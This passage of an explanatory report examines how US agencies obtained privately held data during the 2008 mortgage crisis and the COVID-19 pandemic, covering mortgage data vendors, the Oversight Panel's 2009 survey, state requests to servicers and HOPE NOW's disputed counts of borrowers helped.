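# Governments' reliance on privately held data in the 2008 and COVID-19 crises

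## The two crises and the data that governments did not hold

Privately held data are the records that companies and other private bodies keep in the course of their own work, such as records of mortgage payments, free hospital beds and phone locations. Governments can usually do without most of these records, but in the US mortgage crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the COVID-19 pandemic, which reached the country in early 2020, officials had to obtain them before they could tell how bad things were, where to send help and whether the help was working. Governments now face a similar problem with the most capable AI models, because the companies that build them know more about them than any public body does.

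In both crises, private companies already held most of the relevant data because they had collected it for ordinary business reasons. The mortgage records from the 2008 crisis are harder to trace than the COVID-19 data, because the company that made a loan was often not the one that would lose money if the borrower stopped paying.

### How a mortgage passed from lender to investor

*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) describes securitization, the process that turns mortgages into securities. A borrower applies to a lender, sometimes through a broker. The lender checks the application, lends the money and then sells the loan, in a pool with many others, to an arranger, which may be an investment bank or another large lender. The lender makes part of its profit from this sale. In the paper's example, a pool with $100 million of principal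 sells for $102 million because the buyer expects years of interest. The arranger sets up a trust, a legal entity that protects investors if the lender or the arranger goes bankrupt. The trust buys the loans with money it raises by issuing securities. Investors such as pension funds buy these securities, usually through an asset manager and with a credit rating to guide them.

The trust employs a servicer to collect the monthly payments. The servicer passes the money on, keeps the accounts, holds funds for property tax and insurance, contacts borrowers who fall behind and supervises foreclosures. It also handles loss mitigation, which means trying to avoid foreclosure, mainly through payment plans and changes to the loan's terms. The servicer therefore learns of a missed payment before the investor or any regulator does, and it knows what it then offered the borrower.

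By the middle of the decade lenders were selling most of their riskier loans. Ashcraft and Schuermann use the ratio of securities issued to loans made as a rough measure of the share sold. For subprime loans it rose from 46 percent in 2001 to 75 percent in 2006. Across loans of all kinds, third parties owned about 88 percent of the 34.7 million mortgages that fourteen large banks and savings institutions serviced, according to figures gathered by two federal regulators, OCC and OTS (2008). The thirty largest subprime servicers handled 89 percent of the market by value in 2006, so an official who wanted to know about subprime borrowers needed records from only a few dozen companies.

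The categories of mortgage were loosely defined. Prime loans went to borrowers with good credit. *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults* (Mayer, Pence and Sherlund, 2008) describes subprime loans as generally aimed at people with tarnished credit histories and little saved for a down payment. Alt-A loans, between the two, went to people with smaller blemishes or to those who could not, or would not, fully document their income or assets. The paper classes loans by the pool in which they were sold, while one of the regulators, the OCC (2008), classes them by the borrower's credit score: prime from 660 up, Alt-A from 620 to 659, and subprime below 620. The two methods give very different results. The median score in the Alt-A pools was around 705, so more than half of those loans would have counted as prime under the regulator's rule.

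Mayer and colleagues count a loan as seriously delinquent when it is at least 90 days past due or in foreclosure. By that measure, the share of subprime loans that were seriously delinquent rose from about 5.6 percent in mid-2005 to more than 21 percent in July 2008. Two of the three economists worked at the Federal Reserve Board, yet they used data licensed from a commercial vendor. They noted that no precise national figures existed on how many foreclosures were completed once started.

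### Who needed the mortgage records

Many public bodies shared responsibility for mortgage lending. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described their roles in *Financial Regulation* in January 2009. A month later the Congressional Oversight Panel, which Congress had created to oversee the Treasury's financial rescue program, asked eight federal bodies what they knew about foreclosures and loss mitigation. The panel's report, *Foreclosure Crisis* (2009), called the results "distressing." The table combines the two accounts for the main bodies.

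| Public body | Part in the mortgage market | Mortgage records in early 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Central bank; supervised bank holding companies and nearly 900 state-chartered banks | Apparently only analysis of other parties' data |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Supervised nearly 1,700 national banks | With the OTS, records from fourteen large servicers |
| Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | Supervised savings institutions, or thrifts, which lend mainly for homes | Shared the OCC's collection |
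| Treasury | Ran the rescue program; parent department of the OCC and OTS | The collection of those two offices |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | Insured deposits; main federal supervisor of over 5,200 state-chartered institutions | Detailed records from one failed lender, IndyMac |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) | Supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two federally chartered companies that buy mortgages from lenders | Some figures on modified loans; none on hand for losses in foreclosure |
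| States | Oversaw many lenders outside the banking system; their courts and counties recorded foreclosures | A joint working group followed thirteen mainly subprime servicers |

No federal agency could follow more than 60 percent of the mortgage market. The regulators with the widest view gave that figure themselves in OCC and OTS's *Agencies Release Joint Mortgage Metrics Report For the Second Quarter of 2008* (2008), and it is not in dispute. The Panel also complained that sources counted in different ways, that nobody could verify many of the numbers, and that the figures seldom addressed what Congress most needed to know: why borrowers were defaulting and why modified loans so often failed.

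Part of the explanation is legal. GAO found that 21 of the 25 largest lenders of subprime and other nonprime loans in 2006 were not banks, and federal agencies did not routinely examine such lenders as they did banks. Lenders had to report new mortgages under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, but no nationwide rule required anyone to report how a loan performed afterwards. The Panel did not accept gaps in jurisdiction as a full excuse. Its best evidence was that the FHFA lacked basic loss figures for the companies it supervised. Federal regulators had also never asked for authority to collect more data. Lenders already reported late payments to credit bureaus, so the Panel expected a federal reporting duty to cost little extra.

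### Beds, tests and movement in 2020

In the pandemic, far more organizations held the records than in 2008. Each hospital, whether a business, a charity or a public body, kept its own counts of beds, patients, staff and supplies, which officials call hospital capacity data. Several parts of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which led the federal response, wanted this data. Its preparedness office, ASPR, ran the federal stockpile and sent out medical teams. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracked the disease. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) paid hospitals for much of their work, which gave it leverage over them that the others lacked. State and local health departments needed the same data for their own decisions.

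Hospitals had long reported certain infections to the CDC, but GAO's *COVID-19 HHS’s Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021) cites HHS officials as saying that national reporting of capacity was fragmented before April 2020, when the department launched a new system, HHS Protect. A 2006 law had already required HHS to work with states and localities on a nationwide network for managing outbreaks, and in 2017 GAO had found little progress on it. But the three states whose officials GAO interviewed, Florida, Iowa and New Jersey, already had the means to collect capacity data.

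The American Clinical Laboratory Association, which represents commercial laboratories, wrote in its *ACLA Letter to HHS on Lab Data Reporting Guidance* (2020) that these laboratories had performed most U.S. COVID-19 tests up to that June. The national dataset described in Community Commons' *COVID-19 Diagnostic Laboratory Testing (PCR Testing) Time Series* drew on over 1,000 laboratories and testing sites, including hospital and public health ones. Disease reports generally travel from local health departments to the states and then to the federal government, as Defense One's *The State and Federal Data on COVID-19 Testing Don’t Match Up* (2020) explained. But the CDC had never assembled comprehensive national testing figures for any infectious disease, according to Route Fifty's *America’s Entire Understanding of the Pandemic Was Shaped by Messy Data* (2021). Without a count of tests, nobody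 could tell whether a county with few cases had little disease or had done little testing. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 2020, made reporting a legal duty, and HHS issued instructions to laboratories that June.

Mobility data, the least familiar of the three, measure where and how much people move, using records from phones. Network operators log which mast a phone is using, and companies that make phone software and apps receive location readings or requests for directions. Health officials, and the governors and mayors who had told people to stay home, wanted to know whether people were doing so.

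### Five routes to the data and six measures of each

Officials who need records like these can buy them, usually from a data vendor, which gathers records from many firms and sells access to the combined set. They can also ask the holders, who may agree out of public spirit or in the hope of avoiding stricter measures. A government with the legal power can require the holders to report. It can also hire a company to run the collection, so that hospitals or banks send their figures to that company's system. If none of these options works, it can use what companies choose to release.

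Governments often combine these five routes. The OCC, for example, took records from banks it supervised and used a vendor to combine and check them. The routes differ most in who decides what the data contain. A buyer gets what the vendor already gathers, and the Panel objected to the commercial mortgage sources partly because they relied on voluntary reporting rather than on what regulators needed to know. An agency that can require reports chooses the items itself, but must then wait for the data holders to adapt their systems.

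The form of the data matters however a government obtains them. Loan-level data contain one record for each mortgage. Aggregate data are totals or averages from which nobody can recover a single loan, patient or phone. They are easier to share, but officials cannot regroup them later to answer a new question.

Six measures are used to judge what a route delivers. Suppose a hurricane has struck and a state wants to know how much gasoline is left at privately owned stations.

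- Coverage is the share of the population of interest that the data include, and whom they miss. *Stations that sell 70 percent of the state's gasoline send in figures, but the silent ones are the only stations in the mountains.*
- Definitions are sound when every reporter means the same thing by the same word, which usually takes a data dictionary, a document that defines each item a reporter must supply. *One chain counts the fuel at the bottom of the tank that its pumps cannot reach, and another leaves it out.*
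- Delay is the time from an event to its appearance in figures that an official can use. *A station runs dry on Monday and the state's map shows it as open until Thursday.*
- Validation means checking submitted records for completeness, consistency and truth before anyone uses them. *A clerk sees 90,000 gallons entered for a 9,000-gallon tank and phones the manager.*
- Onward sharing is the passing of data from the body that received them to other agencies, other governments or the public. *The state may look at each station's stock but may not show it to the county fire chief, who has engines to fuel.*
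- Continuity means that the data keep coming, on terms the government can accept, for as long as it needs them. *The largest chain changes hands in the second week and the new owner stops sending the daily file.*

Breaks in continuity are most serious when an agency is dependent on a data source, meaning that it could not replace the source if the holder changed the terms or stopped supplying data. Improving one measure can also worsen another. Careful validation lengthens delay, and a holder may provide fuller records only if the agency agrees not to share them.

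### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2005 | Mortgage rates start to rise and growth in house prices slows | Mayer and colleagues |
| Second half of 2007 | Securitization of new subprime and Alt-A loans grinds to a halt | Mayer and colleagues |
| July 2008 | Congress creates the FHFA | GAO |
| September 2008 | The FHFA takes control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; Lehman Brothers files for bankruptcy | GAO |
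| September 12, 2008 | The OCC and OTS publish their first joint mortgage report | OCC and OTS |
| February 18, 2009 | President Obama announces a national plan to prevent foreclosures | Congressional Oversight Panel |
| March 6, 2009 | The Panel reports that no agency can track the whole market | Congressional Oversight Panel |
| March 29, 2020 | The White House asks hospitals to report patients and capacity to the CDC | GAO |
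| April 2020 | HHS launches HHS Protect; the CDC begins a program to gather detailed test data from every state, which takes just over a year to reach them all | GAO; Route Fifty |
| June 4, 2020 | HHS tells laboratories how to report under the CARES Act | HHS |
| July 15, 2020 | HHS closes the CDC's channel for hospital capacity data | GAO |
| September 2, 2020 | CMS makes reporting a condition of Medicare and Medicaid payment | GAO |

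## Finding out who holds the data, and buying it

An official who needs private data in an emergency should first list who holds it and note, for each holder, where the records come from, which cases never reach that holder, what a single record describes and how old the newest figures are. The US mortgage market between 2005 and 2009 is a good test of such a list. Several organizations published or sold mortgage data, each covering a different part of the market. The Federal Reserve relied on one of them in a meeting whose papers are now public.

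### What the mortgage sources covered

The main public source was the records that lenders filed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). *Housing Finance Micro Data* (Gerardi 2020), a talk by an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reviews what these records contained before the crisis. Lenders reported each application and new loan, with the borrower's income, race and sex, the size of the loan and the location of the home. They did not report credit scores, interest rates, whether the borrower later paid, or the loan-to-value ratio. That ratio is the loan as a share of the home's value, and it is one of the best guides to how badly a fall in home prices will hurt.

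Lenders began marking loans that cost well above the norm only with the 2004 data. The HMDA records were also slow to appear. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) compared HMDA figures that stopped at 2007 with an industry survey that ran to the middle of 2008.

Officials had to get data on the performance of individual loans from vendors. LoanPerformance sold loan-level data on mortgages in private-label securities, meaning those that neither Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac nor a government agency had guaranteed. The trustees of the loan pools supplied the records. The Congressional Oversight Panel wrote that the data "supposedly" covered over 80 percent of the subprime market. But private-label loans made up only 9 to 14 percent of all US mortgage debt, according to Gerardi, so the data covered the riskiest part of the market in detail and almost none of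 the rest. The mortgage industry used the data widely, but Gerardi counts only the Federal Reserve Board and a few researchers as users outside the industry.

Leaving out loans that banks kept could mislead an analyst about the mortgage market's history as well as its size. The payment-option mortgage, which lets a borrower pay less than the interest due and adds the shortfall to the debt, became notorious in the boom. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) point out that it made up a third of new mortgages in California in 1996. Banks kept almost all of these loans until 2004, so they do not appear in data on securitized mortgages before then, and anyone who had only that data would have thought the product was new.

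McDash, the other main vendor, gathered its records from large servicers, so its data included loans that banks had kept and loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought, as well as private-label ones. The Panel estimated that McDash covered 40 to 50 percent of subprime loans and about the same share of prime ones. Gerardi puts its coverage at 50 to 70 percent of the whole market, depending on the year. Buying both products did not produce a full count, because many private-label loans appeared in both and loans handled by smaller servicers could be missing entirely.

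| Source | Who supplied the records | Coverage | Main gaps | How current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMDA | Lenders, by law | Applications and new loans | Credit scores, loan-to-value ratios, later payments | Yearly |
| LoanPerformance securities data | Trustees of private-label pools | Over 80 percent of subprime; 9 to 14 percent of all mortgage debt was private-label | Loans that banks kept or sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac; many second mortgages | Monthly |
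| McDash | Large servicers | 40 to 70 percent, by different estimates | Loans at other servicers | Monthly |
| Mortgage Bankers Association survey | Over 120 lenders, voluntarily | 80 to 85 percent of the market | Detail on single loans; anything on loss mitigation | Quarterly |
| RealtyTrac | Court filings | Foreclosures | Loan characteristics; late payments; loss mitigation | Monthly |

Two sound measures of the subprime share of mortgages could differ widely. In 2005, subprime loans were 13.4 percent of outstanding mortgages in the Mortgage Bankers Association's survey, where servicers decided which loans to call subprime. By the HMDA measure of high-cost loans, they were about 25 percent of new mortgages. Gerardi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the definitions and partly to timing. Subprime lending was growing, and subprime borrowers tended to pay off or replace their loans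 sooner, so these loans were a larger share of new lending than of existing debt. Officials planning help for current borrowers needed the share of outstanding loans, while those watching lending standards needed the share of new ones.

GAO chose the LoanPerformance securities data for its July 2009 study of nonprime loans by congressional district. Members of Congress could therefore look up securitized nonprime mortgages in their district, but not similar loans that local banks had made and kept.

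### How the Federal Reserve read the data in June 2005

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, discussed house prices at its meeting on June 29 and 30, 2005. The exhibits are in *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee* (Gallin, Lehnert and colleagues, 2005). Joshua Gallin, a staff economist, told the committee that housing might be overvalued by as much as 20 percent. His colleague Andreas Lehnert then discussed how a fall in prices would affect borrowers and lenders.

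Lehnert combined a second LoanPerformance product, built from servicers' records, with the Federal Reserve's accounts of national debt and a federal index of house prices to estimate how much borrowers owed relative to the current value of their homes. *House Prices and Mortgage Finance* (Lehnert 2005) includes a chart of these estimates, in which more than half of borrowers owed less than 70 percent of their home's value in both September 2003 and March 2005. The newest figures were about three months old, which was recent by the standards of the time.

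A second chart showed that if home prices dropped by 30 percent, about 35 percent of borrowers would owe more than their homes were worth. The same calculation eighteen months earlier had given about 43 percent, so things seemed to be improving. Lehnert concluded that most borrowers had substantial equity (the part of a home's value not owed to a lender), but noted that some households had borrowed very heavily. According to the prepared remarks that Gerardi quotes, the mortgage system "might bend, but will likely not break" if prices fell a long way.

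The reassurance appeared in the committee's published minutes, where the Federal Reserve (2005) recorded that home values had risen faster than mortgage debt on average, "so that loan-to-value ratios had fallen." Another staff economist, David Stockton, told the meeting that the staff were worried about house prices but did not necessarily see "profound consequences" for policy, according to Institutional Investor's *Minutes Show Fed Underestimated Housing Risk*.

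The equity figures were wrong mainly because they counted only the first mortgage on each home, and by 2005 many buyers were taking out two loans at once. If a family bought a $200,000 house with a first mortgage of $160,000 and a second of $40,000, a record of the first loan would show a loan-to-value ratio of 80 percent and $40,000 of equity, but the family would have no equity. If the price then fell by 10 percent, the family would owe $20,000 more than the house was worth.

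Gerardi cites later figures from 89 metropolitan areas that show how much this mattered, taken from a 2012 paper by the economists Glaeser, Gottlieb and Gyourko. The figures give the ratio at the 75th percentile of buyers, ranked by how much they borrowed.

| Year of purchase | Top quarter's ratio starts at, first mortgage only | Top quarter's ratio starts at, up to three mortgages |
|---|---|---|
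| 2002 | 95 percent | 96 percent |
| 2005 | 80 percent | 99 percent |
| 2006 | 80 percent | 100 percent |

Borrowers were splitting their loans, so first mortgages got smaller as total borrowing grew. Counting only first mortgages therefore understated new buyers' debt and made it appear to fall when it was rising.

Gerardi identifies two further gaps in the staff's data. The staff's figures missed much of the money that owners took out by refinancing into larger mortgages. The second gap concerned interest-only mortgages, on which borrowers at first repay none of the principal. Lehnert's exhibits showed private-label pools of these loans growing from 0.8 percent of home mortgage debt in early 2003 to 3.6 percent two years later, which still seemed small. But the staff had no data that would have shown that interest-only lending was also growing among the loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie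 Mac, which accounted for 30 to 50 percent of new mortgages during the boom.

LoanPerformance's securities data contained a clue to the second mortgages, but it emerged only after later defaults. Gerardi and colleagues found that loans with a reported ratio of exactly 80 percent, about 16 percent of the subprime total, defaulted substantially more often than loans a little above or below. Their borrowers paid no higher interest rate to make up for the risk, and the most likely explanation is that many had second mortgages that nobody had reported. County offices also record every loan secured on a property, and vendors compiled those records. Gerardi says the compiled records go back to around 2000 in almost all of the country's 3,000 or more counties. It is less clear that the staff could have bought them in usable form by June 2005, but an inventory of who else recorded second mortgages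 would have led them to the counties.

Better equity figures might not have changed the committee's mind. Lehnert's chart already showed that a 30 percent fall in home prices would leave a third of borrowers owing more than their homes were worth. The remarks treated a large nationwide fall as unprecedented. According to Gerardi, prices then fell by more than 30 percent in two years.

The committee also lacked data on who would bear the losses. According to the minutes, securitization had passed much of the risk to other investors. Loan-level data could not confirm this because they describe borrowers, not the owners of the securities. Gerardi cites a 2019 study by Cordell, Feldberg and Sass of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities backed by pieces of other securities. Losses were under 1 percent on top-rated subprime securities but 80 percent, or about $325 billion,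 on top-rated CDOs, and the CDO losses fell mainly on the largest investment and commercial banks. Intex, a vendor, sold details of how such securities worked, and Gerardi believes the Federal Reserve would have been much better placed to see the danger with Intex's data.

### Was the data missing or misread?

Kroszner (2008), a member of the Federal Reserve Board, partly blamed poor data for the crisis in a December 4 speech, *Improving the Infrastructure for Non-Agency Mortgage-Backed Securities*. The "paucity and inaccessibility" of loan data, he said, was one reason private-label securities could spread so fast in 2005 and 2006 while lending standards slipped.

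Kroszner traced the problem back several decades. Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the government agency Ginnie Mae guaranteed the securities they sponsored, so investors gained little by studying the underlying loans. Nobody had built a standard, widely available set of loan-level data by the time sales of securities without a guarantee began to grow rapidly. Buyers of these securities relied on credit rating agencies, and few outsiders could check the ratings.

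Kroszner thought that better data would not necessarily have kept investors away and that the securities themselves were too complicated. Some trusts set up in 2006 held three separate pools of mortgages and divided the payments among more than a dozen securities under elaborate rules. An investor with perfect loan records would still have had to work through those rules for every deal.

Gerardi and colleagues took nearly the opposite view: the available data were good enough to foresee heavy losses, and people went wrong about house prices. They split the growth in foreclosures into two parts. With f for foreclosures, p for house prices and t for time,

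df/dt = (df/dp) × (dp/dt).

The first factor on the right is how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and the second is how prices change over time. An analyst in 2005 could have been wrong about either. To find out which, the economists estimated the first factor using only data through 2004, then supplied the house prices that actually followed. Their models forecast a large rise in foreclosures from 2007. The economists say the estimate was possible, "although not necessarily easy," to make at the time.

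The economists ran the test on two sets of records that differed in ways that matter to data buyers. LoanPerformance's records followed individual loans. Records from the Warren Group, a firm that had tracked Massachusetts home buyers since the late 1980s, followed each owner's whole time in a home. A borrower who refinances three times and then defaults appears as three successes and one failure in the loan data, but as a single failure in the ownership data. The loan data also had little on mortgages made before 1999, so they barely covered a period of falling house prices, though Massachusetts had been through one. Models built on the loan data predicted a smaller rise in foreclosures than occurred. As far as the economists could tell, the industry had made little use of the Warren Group's records.

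For their second test, Gerardi and colleagues read what analysts had written during the boom. In August 2005 one large investment bank calculated that a typical subprime deal would lose 17 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent over its life. When Gerardi and colleagues were writing, market prices implied a loss of 18.3 percent, so the bank had the first factor almost exactly right. But it gave that fall in house prices a probability of only 5 percent, compared with 50 percent for a 5 percent rise.

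Foote and colleagues argue against Kroszner more bluntly, describing the market as "awash in information." They point out that the prospectus for a pool of mortgages gave investors detailed information about the loans in it.

All four economists who wrote the first of these papers worked in the Federal Reserve System, and one of them, Lehnert, had presented the 2005 figures. A finding that house prices were the main surprise reflects better on the staff than a finding that they misread borrowers' debts. The test is still persuasive, and the bank's report is hard to explain if nobody had adequate data. There is better evidence that people misjudged prices than that missing data caused the boom.

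Kroszner's narrower point holds up well. A bank or a central bank could subscribe to LoanPerformance, but most outsiders could not check its conclusions. Gerardi and colleagues themselves found that borrowers' total debts were partly hidden from investors, and they could not rule out a decline in lending standards that the data did not capture. Gerardi later shifted emphasis, concluding in the 2020 talk that poor data had led policymakers to overestimate how well the market could withstand a fall in prices.

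### The Oversight Panel's survey in 2009

Four years after the June 2005 meeting, foreclosures were at about three times their historic rate, and federal agencies still relied on much the same products. The Congressional Oversight Panel had legal power to demand information when it surveyed the eight federal bodies that February, but its report includes data from only three of them (the FDIC and, jointly, the OCC and OTS).

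Most agencies had little original data, and those that had some had done little analysis of it. Several subscribed to both LoanPerformance and McDash. The Panel accepted that both were reliable and detailed enough for studying why borrowers defaulted, but neither covered the whole market. The Federal Housing Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs tracked some aspects of the mortgages they insured or guaranteed, about 10 percent of the total. The OCC and OTS had recently begun using an expanded version of McDash's service for their fourteen large servicers, but even they could see at most 60 percent of the market. The Panel concluded that there was no comprehensive public or private source.

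The broader private sources were no substitute. The Mortgage Bankers Association's survey covered more of the market than any other, but it had no data on loss mitigation and could not be used to determine why borrowers defaulted. RealtyTrac counted foreclosure filings, and one home can have several. Many foreclosures also stop before the home is sold, because the borrower catches up on payments or reaches an agreement with the lender. Completed foreclosure sales were a more reliable measure, but they came much later.

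The Panel thought Congress and the administration needed to know how many foreclosures were preventable (in the sense that some other step would have cost the lender less), what the failing loans had in common, and what stood in the way of loss mitigation. None of the sources contained enough information to settle these questions.

Gaps in the data kept regulators from settling a dispute over loan modifications. Data gathered by the OCC and OTS showed a high rate of re-default, meaning that many borrowers fell behind again after a servicer had modified their loans. The head of the OTS took this as proof that modifications could not work. The head of the OCC replied that it proved only that these particular modifications had not worked. Nobody could say who was right without knowing whether the modifications had lowered monthly payments a great deal or barely changed them.

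State and county records were no help in the short run. Foreclosure procedures differed from state to state, many foreclosures never went through a court, and some offices still kept records by hand. Because foreclosures had been rare since the Great Depression, many places had never invested in compiling records of them. But the Panel wrote that federal agencies should have started collecting more data "months, if not years ago." The OCC and OTS did not announce plans to do so until after the Panel had sent its survey.

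The Panel's report recommended that Congress require every company that serviced mortgages, whether or not it was a bank, to report how those loans were performing. Federal regulators would have to analyze the results and share them with the public. Four of the Panel's five members voted for the report.

In the meantime, the Panel itself depended on private figures. Its estimate that about a fifth of homeowners owed more than their homes were worth was based on a report by First American CoreLogic, a sister business of LoanPerformance. Its forecast that 8.1 million homes would go through foreclosure by the end of 2012 came from the bank Credit Suisse. The Panel could not recalculate these figures with different assumptions about house prices or unemployment.

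### When the sellers merge

Both vendors later changed hands. LoanPerformance belonged to First American, a title insurance group that split in two in 2010, leaving the data business in a separate company, CoreLogic. McDash passed to Lender Processing Services, then to Black Knight, and in 2023 to Intercontinental Exchange, which also owns the New York Stock Exchange. The agencies that bought the data had no say in these sales.

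The market for county property records shows how few sellers there can be. In 2014 CoreLogic wanted to buy DataQuick. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, objected that this would cut the number of firms selling such records nationwide from three to two. The commission allowed the purchase on condition that CoreLogic license its data to RealtyTrac, so that there would still be three sellers.

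When fewer companies sell the data, a government buyer has less power to negotiate the price or who else may see the data. It can also lose a way to check the data's accuracy. An agency that buys loan records from one company and property records from another can compare them to find hidden second mortgages, but if one company owns both, the same error or change of method may affect both. A new seller also can't quickly replace an old one, because it may be unable to recreate the years of monthly payment records that an analyst needs to see how borrowers behaved in the last downturn.

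The Federal Reserve has since become less dependent on vendors, though it still buys McDash's data, which Gerardi described in 2020 as covering 160 million loans. Since 2012 it has also collected loan-level data directly from the largest banks for its stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. For January 2018 alone, 29 banking groups submitted 21 million records of first mortgages and 6 million records of home equity loans, the kind of second debt that had been missing from the data in 2005.

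## Asking companies for figures: the states and the HOPE NOW alliance

Officials could not tell from the mortgage data on sale in 2007 how many struggling borrowers were getting help from their servicers, so a group of states asked the servicers directly. Thirteen of the 20 largest subprime servicers sent figures. Several of the others declined, citing either their federal regulator or HOPE NOW, an industry alliance that was planning its own data collection.

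### The states' request

The State Foreclosure Prevention Working Group grew out of a meeting in Chicago in July 2007. Mark Pearce, a North Carolina banking official, described its work to Congress that December in *Accelerating Loan Modifications, Improving Foreclosure Prevention, and Enhancing Enforcement* (Pearce, 2007). He said its members came from the offices of 11 state attorneys general, two state banking departments and the national association of state bank supervisors. Starting in September, they met with the 20 largest subprime servicers, which handled about 93 percent of the country's subprime loans. The officials wanted servicers to modify loans on a large scale, but the meetings did not give them good figures on how many modifications servicers were making or what kinds.

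The group therefore sent every servicer the same form. It covered the number and type of loans, how many borrowers were behind on payments, what the servicer had done for them, and when adjustable-rate loans would reset. Many subprime mortgages had a low fixed rate for the first two or three years and then reset, usually to a higher rate that moved with the market. Servicers supplied totals instead of loan-level data, which was less work for them but meant the group could not check the totals against individual loans.

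Servicers could refuse, but they had reason to take the officials' requests seriously. State regulators and attorneys general had recently won a $325 million settlement from the subprime lender Ameriquest. The settlement may have persuaded some servicers to cooperate and made other servicers' lawyers wary of handing over figures.

Pearce told Congress on December 6 that the first figures should arrive within a couple of weeks. The group published its first report on February 7, 2008. It covered October 2007, which had ended more than three months earlier.

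### Why some servicers refused

The thirteen servicers that answered handled about 58 percent of the subprime market. Subtracting that from the share of all twenty leaves about 35 percent for the seven that did not answer, so they were slightly larger on average.

Wells Fargo cited advice or direction from the OCC, which supervised it as a national bank. Chase cited both the OCC and its own part in HOPE NOW's data project. Washington Mutual, a savings institution that the OCC did not supervise, also cited HOPE NOW. Other servicers raised confidentiality concerns.

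A state can try to address concerns about confidentiality by agreeing in writing who will see the figures. Such an agreement could not resolve the other objections, which amounted to claims that a different body had a better right to the data or was already dealing with it. A national bank ran little risk by following the OCC's advice, because the states had much less power over it than the OCC, which could examine and punish it.

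The HOPE NOW objection was weaker, because the alliance had barely begun to collect figures. At the December hearing where Pearce also spoke, its executive director, Faith Schwartz (2007), promised that HOPE NOW would develop measures of late payments and outcomes based on common definitions. By late January it had figures from nine servicers. The states had already shown their form to HOPE NOW members, so a servicer could in principle have prepared one set of figures and sent it to both.

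In February 2008 New York's governor said federal preemption, which exempts national banks from many state laws, had kept states from acting against abusive lenders. John Dugan, who headed the OCC, called this "just plain wrong" and said the worst abuses came from brokers and lenders that only the states supervised (Dugan 2008).

On February 7, the day the states' first report came out, the OCC met with nine large national banks to discuss monthly reporting. Three weeks later it ordered them to report. In its announcement, the OCC (2008) said that it had been working on mortgage measures for some time and that state agencies would be able to get the subprime figures through HOPE NOW. In the OCC's letter to the banks, Dugan stressed the need to "build upon, and not conflict with" the alliance's collection. Banks could meet the order by having HOPE NOW's contractor send in their data. In March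 the OCC encouraged all national bank servicers to use the alliance's standards for reporting modifications of adjustable subprime loans, and it named an employee of McDash, the data vendor, as the contact for that reporting.

The OCC's approach is defensible. Banks that all follow one set of definitions will produce better numbers than banks answering several overlapping forms, and the OCC wanted data on every mortgage the banks serviced, prime or subprime. But neither the announcement nor the letter addressed the advice that two banks said they had received. The arrangement also left the states dependent on an industry alliance for data about its own members.

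An agency planning a similar request should first ask the companies' main regulator to confirm in writing that it does not object. If an industry body is already collecting data, the agency can ask companies for copies of what they submit to it. If a company declines because another collection is planned, the agency should ask when it will start and who will see the results. The states could have tested the HOPE NOW objection in December 2007 by asking these questions.

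### What HOPE NOW counted as help

On October 10, 2007, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Housing Secretary Alphonso Jackson announced the alliance, which their departments had encouraged its members to form. The founding release from HOPE NOW (2007) listed servicers such as Chase, Wells Fargo and Washington Mutual, along with trade associations and counseling groups. The members planned to write to borrowers at risk, improve contact between servicers and counselors, and find ways for servicing contracts to pay for counseling. The release did not mention collecting data.

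The industry paid for the alliance and did most of its work. Schwartz told Congress in April 2008 that servicers' fees covered the alliance's costs and that only three people were on its payroll (House Committee on Financial Services, *Hearing of the Subcommittee on Housing and Community and Opportunity*, 2008).

HOPE NOW, an alliance run by the industry, asked its members how many subprime borrowers they had helped and scaled the answers up to the whole industry. Schwartz (2008) gave the first results in January, in *Growing Mortgage Foreclosure Crisis*. Nine servicers had supplied data for the second half of 2007. They held about 58 percent of subprime loans, about the same share as the states' figures covered. The alliance estimated that the industry had helped 370,000 subprime borrowers, 250,000 of them with formal repayment plans and 120,000 with modifications. HOPE NOW then had 25 member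 servicers, covering over 90 percent of the subprime market.

A month later, the estimate for the same six months was much higher. MortgageOrb's *HOPE NOW Releases New Numbers* reported that, according to data from fourteen servicers, 545,000 subprime and 324,000 prime borrowers had received help, a total of 869,000. The estimated share of delinquent subprime borrowers who had received help rose from 39 percent to 68 percent.

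More respondents should make an estimate more reliable, but they do not usually raise it by almost half when the first version already covered the whole industry. Either the new servicers were helping borrowers at a far higher rate, some of the original nine had changed their counts, or the alliance had changed its method, and outsiders could not tell which. Even a simple count of letters changed. In December, Schwartz put HOPE NOW's November mailing at more than 300,000 letters, and in January at more than 215,000.

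Three-quarters of the 869,000 cases that HOPE NOW counted as "helped" were repayment plans, in which a borrower makes up missed payments on top of the regular ones. Such a plan suits someone who has been ill for two months but does little for a borrower who could never afford the loan. HOPE NOW also counted plans when servicers started them, whether or not the borrower kept up the payments.

People who repeated the numbers tended to leave out these qualifications. In January Paulson cited the 370,000 in *Secretary Paulson Statement on HOPE NOW Progress Report* and praised the alliance for working to prevent a market failure "without forcing American taxpayers to pay the bill." In February he cited the 869,000 in *Statement by Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr. on New Private Sector Effort*, though he also pressed HOPE NOW to publish monthly figures within 30 days. By April the running total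 was 1,376,000. National Mortgage Professional's *NFCC and MSN Money release consumer survey results on Capitol Hill* (2008) described the cases from the first quarter of 2008 as homeowners who "were able to stay in their homes." HousingWire reported that administration officials were still using HOPE NOW's totals as proof of success in June, when the OCC published a far lower count for its nine banks.

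At the April hearing, Representative Keith Ellison asked how many of the cases were permanent modifications. Schwartz did not have that figure and had "no loan level data" on the question, though a recent survey had found that over 60 percent of modifications to certain adjustable loans would last at least five years.

### What the states learned from thirteen servicers

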